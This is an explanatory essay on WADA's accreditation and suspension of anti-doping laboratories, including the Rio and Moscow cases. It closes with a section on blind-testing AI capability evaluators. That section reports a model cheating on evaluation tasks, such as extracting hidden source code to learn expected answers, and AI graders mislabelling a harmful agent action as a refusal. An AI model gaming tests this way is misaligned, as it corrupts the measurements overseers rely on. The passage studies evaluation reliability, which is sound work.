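In this carbon isotope test, an analyst separates the steroids in the urine, burns each one to carbon dioxide and measures how much of the carbon is carbon-13, a heavier form. Synthetic testosterone usually contains less carbon-13 than the body's own steroids. If the steroids are poorly separated, carbon from another compound gets into the measurement, which can make natural testosterone look synthetic or hide doping.

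A fault of this kind would explain Solberg's result, but WADA does not appear to have said publicly what was wrong. The laboratory regained permission to use the method in October 2012, according to Inside World Football's *Rio’s doping control lab for 2014 World Cup and 2016 Olympics reinstated*.

About ten months later, WADA suspended the whole laboratory, effective 8 August 2013. On 27 August, WADA (2013) announced that it was revoking the accreditation from 25 September, citing non-compliance with the laboratory standard and its technical documents. *WADA revokes status of Rio de Janeiro laboratory*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, quoted the phrase "repeated failures", but Owen (2013) noted in *WADA revokes accreditation of Rio doping control lab* that WADA did not specify the failures.

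Athletics Illustrated later reported that the laboratory had failed a "blind" quality test, but WADA's announcement did not mention this. If the report is correct, WADA's test programme found a problem at a laboratory that had already accused an innocent athlete. Athletics Illustrated did not specify whether the laboratory had missed drugs, reported false positives or measured badly.

Brazil was due to host the football World Cup less than ten months later. FIFA had to fly the players' samples roughly 9,000 kilometres to Lausanne, according to The Sports Integrity Initiative (2016).

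### A new laboratory, and a third sanction

Brazil spent "many millions of dollars" on a new building and equipment for the laboratory, according to WADA's *Report of the Independent Observers* (2016). WADA sends these observers to watch the testing at the Olympic Games. New staff trained at other accredited laboratories, and foreign experts came to Rio to teach. WADA re-accredited the laboratory on 12 May 2015, less than 20 months after the revocation took effect. The Shanghai laboratory, which had no Olympic deadline, later took more than four years to go from candidacy to accreditation.

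WADA's staff visited the laboratory in August and November 2014, November 2015 and April 2016. On 22 June 2016, 44 days before the Games opened, WADA suspended it again, citing "a non-conformity" with the laboratory standard (WADA, 2016). The suspension was to last six months or until the laboratory had solved the problem, according to theScore's *WADA suspends accreditation of Rio doping laboratory*. Chemistry World's *Brazilian anti-doping lab failed to conform to international standards* reported that WADA would not say where the laboratory had fallen short, and suggested that the issue could be equipment, administration or personnel.

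It is therefore impossible to tell whether the April visit missed the fault, led to its discovery or came before it arose. WADA visited again in July and lifted the suspension on the 20th, after 28 days. The athletes' village opened four days later, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) began its own testing programme the same day.

Four weeks is a short time to correct a serious fault and check the correction. The fault may have been small, or everyone may have hurried because the Games were approaching. WADA attached the condition that outside experts confirm every adverse finding before the laboratory reported it. Accredited laboratories normally needed a second opinion only for the blood-boosting hormone EPO. The laboratory complied throughout the Games. This protected athletes from another false accusation like Solberg's, but the condition did not cover samples that the laboratory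 reported as negative.

WADA had now sanctioned the same laboratory three times in less than five years, twice shortly before Brazil hosted one of the world's largest sporting events. WADA was evidently willing to embarrass a host country. Outsiders know which analytical method was involved in only one of the three cases, and they don't know the exact fault in any of them.

### How the laboratory did at the Games

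The observers were impressed. More than 60 experts from 20 accredited laboratories joined the Brazilian staff, and the laboratory ran day and night in three shifts. It reported 28 adverse findings. Therapeutic use exemptions covered half of them, and the IOC pursued the rest as doping violations.

WADA also sent six double-blind samples, and the laboratory reported all six correctly. If all six contained a drug that the laboratory should have found, a laboratory that missed one positive in three would have had a 9 per cent chance of a perfect score, and one that missed one in ten would have had a 53 per cent chance. So the result is good evidence that the laboratory was not very poor, but weak evidence that it was excellent. The result also applies to the laboratory as it was staffed at the time, with 60 visiting experts who later left.

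Reanalysis of stored samples from Rio has produced ten adverse findings in total, which the laboratory may have missed in 2016 (ITA, 2026). The latest cases all involved anabolic steroids, and the laboratory had reported those samples as negative. The ITA attributes most of these findings mainly to methods that did not exist in 2016, so they are weak evidence that the laboratory did poor work. The ITA does not say how many of the drugs, if any, a better laboratory could have detected at the time.

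The laboratory had more capacity than the organisers used. They planned 5,380 tests, but because of staffing and logistical failures, they and other organisations collected samples for only 4,882, about 9 per cent fewer. On most days the laboratory received fewer than 200 urine samples, although it had prepared for up to 350. It tested no samples from seven sports, including football and tennis, for EPO and similar drugs, although WADA's rules set a minimum of 10 per cent for each sport. The laboratory ran these tests only when the IOC requested them, so accreditation could not have prevented the omission.

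### Other suspensions, by cause

Rio was the last of five laboratories that WADA suspended within ten weeks in 2016, after Lisbon, Beijing, Bloemfontein and Madrid. All five are unlikely to have deteriorated at the same time. WADA had stepped up its checks after the Moscow scandal, according to theScore's *World Anti-Doping Agency suspends Romanian laboratory*. Craig Reedie, then WADA's president, also referred to "more stringent laboratory monitoring standards" (*WADA President statement regarding recent accredited laboratory suspensions*). The number of suspensions in a year therefore depends on how closely WADA checks laboratories as well as on how well they work.

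Analytical faults are the easiest cause to identify, and many involve isotope ratio testing. WADA found problems with this method in Rio, Bangkok, Stockholm, New Delhi and Bloemfontein. Gulf News' *WADA imposes 6-month ban due to failure to conform with international standards* reported that it was one of several faults in New Delhi. The method is technically demanding, and laboratories use it on only some samples, so analysts get less practice with it than with routine screening. In Bangkok in 2012 and Stockholm in 2018, WADA barred only this method, and the laboratories continued their other work.

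The Paris laboratory was unusual in reporting its own analytical problems. WADA (2017) responded by provisionally suspending all its work, without saying publicly what the problems were. The suspension may have been necessary to protect athletes, but it may also tempt directors of other laboratories to fix faults quietly instead of reporting them. The later points system partly addresses this by deducting penalty points when a laboratory reports its own fault, but a smaller penalty helps little if the laboratory has to stop work anyway.

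Suspension works best when a laboratory's staff can correct the fault themselves. The staff in Athens could not do this alone, because the faults WADA (2019) cited included a lack of institutional support and investment. When a laboratory is short of money, suspension also takes away its income from testing, so it helps only if the threat of losing the laboratory persuades the host to pay. WADA later revoked the Athens laboratory's accreditation, so the threat apparently did not persuade its host.

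Sports Illustrated's *World Anti-Doping Agency suspends Madrid lab's accreditation* (2016) reported that the laboratory was suspended because Spain's anti-doping agency was non-compliant. But DW's *WADA suspends Madrid lab's accreditation* (2016) opened with the laboratory's "failure to meet international standards". So a suspension can damage a laboratory's reputation even if nobody has found anything wrong with its analyses.

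The Bucharest case is a reason to distrust short official explanations. WADA (2018) announced a six-month suspension for "a number of non-conformities". But according to a Der Spiegel account summarised in Romania Insider's *Media*, an informant had told WADA that the laboratory was hiding positive results. WADA's investigators made a surprise visit and confiscated the samples. A day later, they watched someone log in to ADAMS and change the results from negative to positive. If this account is right, WADA described alleged concealment in much the same words as it uses for technical faults, such as a badly maintained instrument.

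Even a specific reason for a suspension may be incomplete. WADA (2016) told the Bloemfontein laboratory to correct faults identified in EQAS, but *Athletes can trust drug tests despite lab bans*, a Reuters report published by SBS, said the laboratory had closed to update its facilities. Both could be true if old equipment caused the faults.

For several other laboratories, the public reason is too general to classify. Beijing fell short of quality standards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Wada suspends accreditation of Beijing anti-doping lab for four months*. Avis d'experts' *WADA suspends accreditation of Qatar's anti-doping laboratory* gave a similar reason for Doha. According to Sport24's *WADA shuts Bloem lab over irregularities* (2017), WADA withdrew Almaty's accreditation because the laboratory had not resolved its faults, but did not say what they were.

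The table covers the main cases apart from Rio, Moscow and Penang, but it is not a complete list of WADA's sanctions. Outcomes marked "back by May 2025" are based on an Associated Press report in Newsday, which listed the countries whose laboratories could take African samples. A dash means the source gives no detail.

| Cause | Laboratory and start | Stated reason | Announced length | Outcome | Source |
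|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Bangkok, 20 November 2012 | Isotope ratio method | Up to six months, this method only | Other work continued | WADA |
| Analytical | Bloemfontein, 3 May 2016 | Faults identified in EQAS | Until 30 September 2016 | Revoked June 2017; re-accredited September 2018 | WADA, Sport24 |
| Analytical | Stockholm, 1 August 2018 | Isotope ratio method | Six months, this method only | Other work continued | WADA |
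| Analytical | New Delhi, 20 August 2019 | Several faults, including isotope ratio method | Up to six months | Back by May 2025 | Gulf News, Newsday |
| Analytical, then several faults | Bloemfontein, September 2023 | Isotope ratio method; "multiple" faults from March 2024 | Restriction, then suspension from 1 March 2024, extended to 1 March 2025 | Revoked May 2025 | Newsday |
| Analytical, self-reported | Paris, 24 September 2017 | Analytical issues | Until the end of disciplinary proceedings | — | WADA |
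| Resources | Athens, October 2019 | Lack of support and investment, among other faults | Up to six months | Revoked | WADA, WADA |
| National agency | Madrid, 6 June 2016 | Spain's agency non-compliant | — | Reinstated | Sports Illustrated, WADA |
| Alleged concealment | Bucharest, 29 November 2017 | "A number of non-conformities" | Six months | Reinstated April 2019 | WADA, WADA |
| Unclear | Ankara, before May 2015 | — | Revocation | Re-accredited 12 May 2015 | WADA, The Sports Integrity Initiative |
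| Unclear | Lisbon, 15 April 2016 | Non-compliance with the standard | — | Revoked October 2018; back by May 2025 | WADA, Newsday |
| Unclear | Beijing, April 2016 | Failure to meet quality standards | Four months | Reinstated | South China Morning Post, WADA |
| Unclear | Almaty, by June 2017 | Unresolved faults | Revocation | — | Sport24 |
| Unclear | Doha, 2010s | Failure to meet new quality standards | Four months | Back by May 2025 | Avis d'experts, Newsday |
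| Unclear | Bangkok, November 2019 | Faults found on a visit and in routine work | Up to six months | — | WADA |

### How the faults came to light

Test samples, inspections and complaints all led to suspensions, but the public record is too limited to rank them. WADA directly tied one suspension, Bloemfontein's in 2016, to its test programme. If the press report about Rio's failed blind test in 2013 is correct, Rio's suspension is a second. Both laboratories eventually lost their accreditation, so the test programme may be good at finding laboratories with deep problems, but two cases are far too few to be sure.

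Suspensions more often follow inspections. All three between August and November 2019, in New Delhi, Athens and Bangkok, followed site visits. But poor results in test samples may have prompted a visit, since WADA now uses those results to decide which laboratories to visit first. WADA's announcements mention where it found the faults but usually omit what first made it suspicious.

These cases also took months to decide. In New Delhi, WADA's experts recommended disciplinary proceedings in May 2019, and the suspension began on 20 August. In Athens and Bangkok, about two months passed between those two steps. Unless WADA had imposed temporary limits that it did not mention, the laboratories could keep analysing athletes' samples in the meantime. In Paris and Bucharest, by contrast, provisional suspensions stopped the work at once.

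Complaints and tips exposed the faults that could have harmed athletes most directly. A sports federation uncovered the false accusation against Solberg, and an informant exposed the hidden positives in Bucharest, if Der Spiegel is right. Neither discovery depended on EQAS test samples, and a laboratory that hides selected positives can still do well on them.

### Did the laboratories recover?

Most laboratories that WADA suspended or revoked later regained their accreditation, at least on paper, so even revocation is often temporary in practice. The Associated Press report in Newsday listed India, Qatar, Portugal, Spain and Turkey as places that could analyse African samples in May 2025. WADA had previously suspended or revoked a laboratory in each of those countries. Mexico City also regained its accreditation, according to a headline from WADA.

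However, suspensions can last much longer than announced. Bucharest's six-month suspension lasted more than 16 months. Bloemfontein was suspended for five months in 2016 but regained its accreditation only in September 2018, 28 months after it closed (University of the Free State, 2018). Lisbon was still suspended when WADA revoked its accreditation in October 2018, two and a half years after the suspension began. The 12-month limit in the 2027 edition would normally have forced an earlier decision.

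Some recoveries also did not last. Rio regained its full scope in October 2012 and lost all of it the next August. WADA re-accredited the laboratory in 2015 and suspended it again 13 months later. WADA also restricted isotope ratio work at the Bloemfontein laboratory five years after re-accrediting that laboratory, and suspended the Bangkok laboratory seven years after restricting the same method there.

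A second suspension does not show the original correction failed. WADA rarely publishes enough detail to tell whether an old fault returned or a new one appeared. Its requirements also change. The Bloemfontein laboratory's host university said the second suspension there was based partly on technical changes that WADA wanted (Loader (2024)). Still, repeated problems are a reason to keep sending extra test samples for a few years after a laboratory reopens. Passing one final test shows that the laboratory can do the work, perhaps with outside help, but not that it will still have the money and staff to do it later.

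### What it costs to lose a laboratory

How much a suspension burdens everyone else depends largely on how far away the nearest alternative laboratory is. After WADA suspended Lisbon and Madrid in 2016, Spanish and Portuguese samples could go to Barcelona, according to The Sports Integrity Initiative, about 500 kilometres from Madrid and 1,000 from Lisbon. When Bloemfontein closed the same spring, Africa had no accredited laboratory left, and its samples went to Qatar, more than 6,000 kilometres from South Africa.

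The gap lasted 28 months, during which one laboratory would have analysed about 7,000 samples at today's minimum workload. Africa again lost its only full laboratory when WADA suspended Bloemfontein in March 2024 and revoked its accreditation the following year. The Associated Press noted in its report on the revocation that samples carried long distances from remote training centres are more likely to degrade and become unusable. Transport also costs money, so an agency with a fixed budget can afford fewer tests.

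WADA's announcements include no estimate of these costs or count of the tests that organisations cancelled, so it is unclear how much testing Africa lost. Comparing the number of samples collected before and after each closure would be a useful start, provided the comparison separated the effect of the closure from changes in agencies' budgets.

Customs can delay samples longer than the flight does. The six double-blind samples for the Rio Games spent more than ten days in Brazilian customs, even though the IOC had instructions for getting them out. Those samples survived, but a similar delay in sending athletes' samples abroad during the Games would have made the laboratory's deadline impossible to meet. The laboratory had agreed to report ordinary negative results within 30 hours, so that the IOC could act before an athlete competed again. The football World Cup had managed with a laboratory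 on another continent, but the Olympics needed many more tests in a little over two weeks.

Blood samples for the Athlete Biological Passport are the hardest to send to another laboratory. In 2024, WADA let the Bloemfontein laboratory keep analysing them during its suspension, according to Sport24's *WADA suspends South Africa's doping laboratory over multiple non-conformities* (2024). The exemption was sensible because measuring blood cells does not use the isotope ratio method that had led to the original restriction. The laboratory could also continue its other ISO/IEC 17025 work.

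Closures also put more work on the laboratories that remain. Thirty-six were accredited in 2011, according to Degun, and 30 were operating in early June 2016, before Rio closed. Replacements can fail too, as Doha did when WADA suspended it for four months. These problems don't justify keeping an unreliable laboratory open, because athletes need correct results more than they need a laboratory nearby. But WADA could reduce the disruption by arranging a replacement laboratory for each region in advance, including transport and customs clearance.

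## Why did accreditation not stop the fraud in the Moscow laboratory?

The Moscow laboratory kept its WADA accreditation for about four years while its staff, on the orders of Russian officials, reported doped athletes' samples as negative. WADA's test programme checks whether a laboratory can find drugs. The Moscow staff could find them but lied about selected results, so the programme was of little use against this fraud.

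Most of the evidence comes from two inquiries that WADA commissioned. *The Independent Commission Report #1* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2015) described corruption in Russian athletics, including at the laboratory. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor and a member of that commission, then led the second inquiry and published two reports in 2016.

### How a positive became a negative

McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person Report*, describes a procedure that ran from late 2011 until August 2015:

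1. The laboratory ran the initial test on the A sample as usual. If the test showed a likely positive, staff stopped work on the sample.
2. They sent the bottle's code, the collection date and the athlete's sex, sport and event to a go-between at the sports ministry or a centre under it.
3. The go-between gave the code to RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, which looked up the athlete's name on the doping control form.
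4. The deputy minister of sport asked coaches and sports officials about the athlete, then issued one of two orders, "save" or "quarantine".
5. After "quarantine", the laboratory finished the analysis under WADA's rules. After "save", it did no further analysis, entered a negative result in ADAMS and altered its own records to match.

Officials tended to save medal winners and promising athletes by having the laboratory report their positive tests as negative. In McLaren's data, they saved just over half of the Russians who tested positive, but let the laboratory report 88 per cent of the foreigners as positive. McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, counted more than 500 positive initial tests that the laboratory had reported as negative. A confirmation procedure might have overturned some of these positives. But McLaren could not get data from the laboratory's server, so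 he probably missed other cases.

The two inquiries disagree about who was mainly responsible. Pound and colleagues found that the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, was central to the cover-up and had asked for money to hide positive tests. McLaren concluded that the staff were following the ministry's orders and would have lost their jobs if they had refused. Both findings could be true, because the director could have hidden results for the ministry and also charged athletes for it.

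### Competence and honesty

Rodchenkov was a good chemist. In 2012, he and a colleague published a method for detecting steroids long after an athlete had taken them. Meanwhile, according to McLaren's second report, he was developing a steroid mixture that laboratories could detect only for a short time. He knew what other accredited laboratories could find, so belonging to WADA's network made him better at helping athletes avoid detection.

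A blind sample cannot expose this kind of fraud. The staff know that the sample comes from WADA, so they have no athlete to protect, and they risk their accreditation if they don't report the drug. A corrupt laboratory with good chemists can therefore get a perfect score every year, however many blind samples WADA sends.

A double-blind sample can expose the fraud only if the laboratory believes it is one of the samples it has been told to protect. This would have been hard to arrange in Moscow, because an invented athlete would have had no medals and no coach to vouch for them. RUSADA, the obvious organisation to deliver a false Russian sample, was part of the scheme and could have warned the laboratory. WADA would probably have needed another organisation to send in urine that would test positive, under the identity of a real, successful Russian athlete.

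If WADA had managed this with five samples, and officials had saved each with a probability of one half, roughly the rate for Russian athletes, the chance of at least one false negative would have been 97 per cent. But a false negative does not prove dishonesty. The laboratory could have blamed a careless analyst and sent WADA a corrective action report. Even a laboratory that did well on blind samples and badly on double-blind ones might be careless in its routine work. To distinguish carelessness from fraud, WADA would have had to check whether the instrument had detected the drug and what the staff did next.

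### What WADA knew by early 2014

WADA had disciplined the laboratory before 2013, after an internal audit showed that some samples the laboratory had reported as negative were positive. Pound and colleagues write that the laboratory was extremely slow to correct the faults.

In 2012, WADA had witness information that the laboratory was hiding positive tests. WADA chose 67 samples from its targeted testing in Russia and, on 27 September, told the laboratory to send the A and B bottles to Lausanne. According to McLaren's second report, Rodchenkov replaced or tampered with the urine in the A bottles of ten athletes that day. He could not yet open the B bottles, so they still contained the original urine.

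The Lausanne laboratory found signs of six steroids in one sample that Moscow had reported as negative, and commented that "no accredited laboratory should have missed" the result. It could not confirm the finding, partly because too little urine was left. The steroid profile also differed from the one Moscow had recorded, which suggested that the two laboratories had analysed different people's urine. Moscow said that a technician had dropped the sample and substituted other urine to avoid punishment.

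(Pound and colleagues' report is inconsistent here. Another chapter describes the two laboratories' findings as consistent for all 55 samples that had enough urine to test, and mentions only one missed drug, at a level too low to count as Moscow's error.)

In April 2013, WADA's auditors learned that Moscow had analysed about 3,000 samples with a method that did not meet new sensitivity rules. The laboratory reanalysed the samples itself, which was a weak check given that WADA already had reason to distrust it. The reanalysis found six positives that the laboratory had missed, two of them at levels it should have detected.

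A WADA disciplinary committee met in Johannesburg in November 2013 to consider both cases. It did not think the two misses were serious enough to justify suspension on their own. The laboratory had also failed to correct its faults by a deadline of 30 May and, despite extensions, had still not corrected them by 19 July.

The laboratory nevertheless kept its accreditation through the February 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Pound and colleagues understood that there was "a distinct desire" not to revoke it before the Games. They call the outcome a temporary solution for the Olympic period, with further measures to follow, but do not list its conditions. The laboratory had not completed the corrections well after the deadline.

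WADA also had warnings that had nothing to do with test results:

- Police had arrested Rodchenkov in an investigation into drug trafficking. The charges against him were dropped, but his sister was convicted in December 2013 of buying and possessing banned drugs to supply to athletes.
- Darya Pishchalnikova, one of the athletes whose samples went to Lausanne, had written to WADA and the international athletics federation about sample swapping, according to the Russian coach Oleg Popov. He said that officials then forced her to retract.
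- In January 2014, Rodchenkov told WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, that outsiders were interfering with the laboratory's analyses and that he was forced to do things. He would not say what.

A month later, Rodchenkov was running the Olympic laboratory in Sochi.

### Should WADA have suspended the laboratory in 2013?

The record supports a reasonable defence of WADA. It had followed up the witness information, audited the laboratory and brought disciplinary cases, but it had not confirmed any case in which Moscow deliberately hid a finding. The two misses from early 2013 looked like slowness in adopting a new rule. Even the stricter limits in the 2027 edition would probably not have required a suspension, because misses with the same root cause count as one. Suspending the laboratory three months before the Games would also have meant that the organisers had to find other experienced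 staff.

But counting misses was the wrong way to judge this laboratory. The laboratory itself said that an employee had replaced an athlete's urine and let the laboratory report the result. Even if that was untrue, someone had been dishonest, and a better analytical method could not correct that. Together with the missed deadlines, this dishonesty seems enough to have justified a suspension in November 2013, even without proof of a conspiracy.

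The claim that WADA held back because of the Olympics is less certain. Pound and colleagues name no source for it and do not say who had the "desire". They had little reason to invent it, though, since WADA had appointed them and Richard Pound was its founding president.

A suspension would have sent the samples to laboratories that the ministry did not control, so officials could no longer have turned a positive into a negative after the initial test. It would not have ended doping in Russia, because RUSADA's officers took bribes when they collected samples and athletes got advance warning of supposedly surprise tests.

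WADA also missed a chance to find proof in Lausanne. If McLaren is right about the ten A bottles, comparing each with its B bottle would have shown that someone had tampered with the urine. The Lausanne laboratory later destroyed the samples, although WADA had told it to keep them. Pound and colleagues found no evidence of bad intent but were not satisfied with the laboratory's explanation.

### The hunt for stored urine

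The request for the 67 samples alarmed the conspirators because a sample falsely reported as clean still contains the drug. Nobody could check the reports if the urine stayed in Moscow until staff destroyed it, but another laboratory that had both bottles could uncover the fraud.

McLaren found that Russia's security service, the FSB, worked out how to open the supposedly tamper-evident B bottles and first succeeded in February 2013. At Sochi, where foreign experts were working in the laboratory, staff passed bottles through a hole in the wall at night and replaced the urine with clean urine the same athletes had given earlier. After the Games, the Moscow laboratory swapped samples every month.

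In early December 2014, the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary about doping in Russian athletics. On 9 December, WADA ordered the laboratory to keep all its samples. Rodchenkov replied that they were "securely kept, the whole collection". On the Saturday before WADA's inspectors arrived on 17 December, he had 1,417 samples destroyed. He later admitted to Pound's commission and WADA officials that he had done this to limit the audit.

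The true number may be higher than 1,417. McLaren's first report gives that figure in one chapter but "some 8,000", out of about 10,000, in another. His second report says WADA took away more than 3,500 samples, so the figures of 8,000 and 10,000, which would leave only about 2,000, cannot both be right.

Rodchenkov could not destroy newer samples without breaking the rule that laboratories keep negative samples for three months. He listed 37 newer samples that the laboratory had falsely reported as negative. By his account, the deputy minister sent for the FSB, whose officers opened the bottles overnight so that laboratory staff could replace the urine. They had several days to do this because WADA had given advance instructions to preserve the samples.

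### What exposed the fraud

People who had taken part in Russian doping provided the first breakthrough. The runner Yuliya Stepanova secretly recorded her coach and other athletes, and ARD broadcast the allegations. The broadcast led to Pound's commission, which recommended on 9 November 2015 that WADA withdraw the laboratory's accreditation. WADA suspended the accreditation the next day, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA suspends accreditation of Moscow Laboratory with immediate effect*, and revoked it on 15 April 2016.

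The commission had found a cover-up but did not know about the ministry's "save" and "quarantine" orders. The orders emerged after Rodchenkov's allegations became public in May 2016. CBS used conversations that Vitaly Stepanov, a former RUSADA employee, had recorded with Rodchenkov, and The New York Times published Rodchenkov's account. WADA's *Independent Investigation confirms Russian State manipulation of the doping control process* (2016) cites these reports as the reason for McLaren's inquiry.

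Rodchenkov was a problematic witness. He had run the scheme, had given Pound's commission explanations it did not believe, and could reduce his own guilt by blaming the ministry. McLaren argued that he had a strong reason to tell the truth, because the United States might deport him if he lied. That is not very reassuring, but other evidence supports much of his account:

- McLaren's team recovered emails in which the laboratory reported positives and a go-between replied with lists of athletes to save or quarantine. It compared these with the negative results in ADAMS.
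- Of the 37 samples on Rodchenkov's list, 28 matched "save" orders in the team's database.
- A forensic expert examined the caps of 13 seized bottles under a microscope. Rodchenkov had said that one of them had never been opened, but the expert was not told which. He found signs of tampering on the other 12 and none on that one.
- Ten of the 26 seized samples that McLaren's team examined had DNA mismatches or other inconsistencies.

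The emails are the best evidence of who gave the orders. The bottles and DNA show only that someone had replaced urine.

WADA's checks helped but did not uncover the scheme. Reanalysis in Lausanne raised suspicions in 2012 but did not lead to a suspension. The samples seized in 2014 became much more useful after Rodchenkov explained what to look for. Neither inquiry attributes the discovery to EQAS.

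### A second approval, and altered data

WADA let the laboratory resume some blood testing in May 2016, a month after revoking its accreditation. The approval covered only blood for the Athlete Biological Passport and was meant to keep that programme going (The Japan Times, 2021). The Russian government moved the laboratory to Moscow State University, and it analysed samples from sports including tennis, swimming and athletics (Prince George Citizen, *WADA revokes Moscow anti-doping laboratory's licence*).

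The approval ended because someone had tampered with the laboratory's old records. When WADA reinstated RUSADA in September 2018, it required access to the laboratory's data, which WADA copied in January 2019. Its investigators found that data had been deleted and altered before and during the copying. WADA provisionally suspended the laboratory's approval in January 2020, according to LawInSport's *WADA revokes approval of Moscow Laboratory*.

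Russian authorities denied that anyone had altered the data deliberately. But in December 2020, CAS (2020) unanimously found that RUSADA had broken the Code by failing to secure the authentic data for WADA. WADA's disciplinary committee had waited for this ruling at both sides' request, and it then blamed the laboratory's staff for the manipulation. WADA revoked the laboratory's approval in October 2021, almost 21 months after the provisional suspension.

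WADA punished the laboratory for dishonesty. The committee treated the manipulation as a serious breach of the code of ethics that justified revocation, and it did not need proof that the laboratory had analysed any blood badly.

### What the rules now cover

The current rules on independence, on removing stored samples without warning and on reporting a director straight to WADA address what went wrong in Moscow.

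These rules still depend on someone becoming suspicious. Staff at the Moscow laboratory told Pound's commission that an FSB agent visited regularly, and the FSB told some of them not to cooperate with the investigation. A reporting channel is much less useful to people who think the security service is listening. The ministry also ignored the old laboratory standard's requirement for operational independence.

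The main remaining gap is that WADA has no fixed quota for checking whether laboratories' reports on real samples are true. Random reanalysis might have detected the false reports in Moscow. The laboratory reported more than 500 false negatives in under four years, or roughly 135 a year. If it analysed 15,000 samples a year, and another laboratory had rechecked 100 random negatives each year, the chance of finding at least one false report would have been about 60 per cent a year. This assumes that the drugs were confirmable and that nobody had swapped the urine.

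WADA could also compare laboratories' raw data with their reports more often. In June 2015, its auditors found that the Moscow laboratory had reported a full set of tests for EPO and similar drugs on five blood samples but had tested for only one drug. All five samples later tested negative in Cologne, so reanalysis alone would not have revealed the false report.

Such audits would be more reliable if laboratories' instruments automatically sent a copy of each result to a server outside the country. In Moscow, the initial test was genuine, so the copy would have shown the drug even if staff later changed their own records. A copy would not have helped at Sochi, where officials knew in advance which athletes to protect and had the urine replaced before the laboratory analysed it.

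## How could AI evaluators be given blind tests?

An organiser could test AI capability evaluators with reference models, whose abilities it knows in advance, or with recordings of test runs that contain deliberate errors. It could also send the same model to several evaluators, or hide test items among an evaluator's ordinary work. Only recordings are cheap enough to use in the numbers needed for a meaningful error rate. But they only test whether an evaluator reads results correctly, and evaluators also disagree because they run the tests differently.

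### One model, several scores

In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that measures AI abilities, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The estimates were about 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating (METR, 2026).

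Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several long tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. All three come from the same data, so the 24-fold gap between the lowest and the highest is due entirely to scoring.

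The software around a model can affect its results as much as the scoring does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and a program called a harness connects the model to them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. OpenAI designed both features for the model.

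Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the other figure shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. For a capability threshold, the second figure is usually the important one, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can switch on the same features. An evaluator that used only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra fails more than a third of the test.

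People also mix up such figures. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent.

### What the joint exercises found

Government institutes have compared their measurements in three joint exercises. They belong to a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now has the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network has ten members, including the European Union, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026).

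In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B on public question sets. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
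| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gaps in the two columns have different causes. In mathematics, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, so they expected similar scores. When they shared their code and logs, they traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the text. Correcting this raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points. About six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes in Singapore's first result were therefore faults in the testing.

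In reading comprehension, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. The teams differed in elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. A blind test has to distinguish weaker elicitation from a broken answer-reader, which is an error under any rules. Using a plain prompt is an error only if the evaluator's job was to find the model's best performance.

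The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the exercise covered ten languages and two models, and the problems were subjective scoring, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic grading.

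The third exercise dealt with agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI graders disagreed with human ones about whether an agent had behaved safely. One AI grader disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders were usually more lenient. One identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still classed the outcome as an "outright refusal".

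In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Each institute tested different variations in settings, so the results are better evidence about the settings than about the institutes. Doubling the computing allowance made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment probably mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Four of ten attempts at one puzzle failed because its instructions named a file that did not exist.

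(The report of the exercise contains a slip of its own. Its analysis finds that randomness in the model's output, called temperature, hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. Its closing recommendations have the two models the other way round.)

No organiser of these exercises had a correct answer to mark the institutes against. The institutes learned that they disagreed, and often why, but in the first exercise they met weekly and debugged their code together. Working together like this helps improve methods, but it is a poor way to find out how often an institute gets an answer wrong on its own.

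### Models with known abilities

A reference model would serve the same purpose as the urine samples WADA prepares for its blind tests. It would be hard to establish what the model can do, however, because nobody can determine an AI system's abilities from how it was made.

The most reliable approach is to train the ability into a model. Suppose the organiser invents a programming language, writes a manual for it and publishes neither. It makes two copies of an open model, then trains one on the manual and thousands of sample programs and gives the other the same amount of training on something irrelevant. Only the first copy can then write programs in the language, so the second serves as the blank. The organiser confirms the difference by giving both copies problems that a computer can mark.

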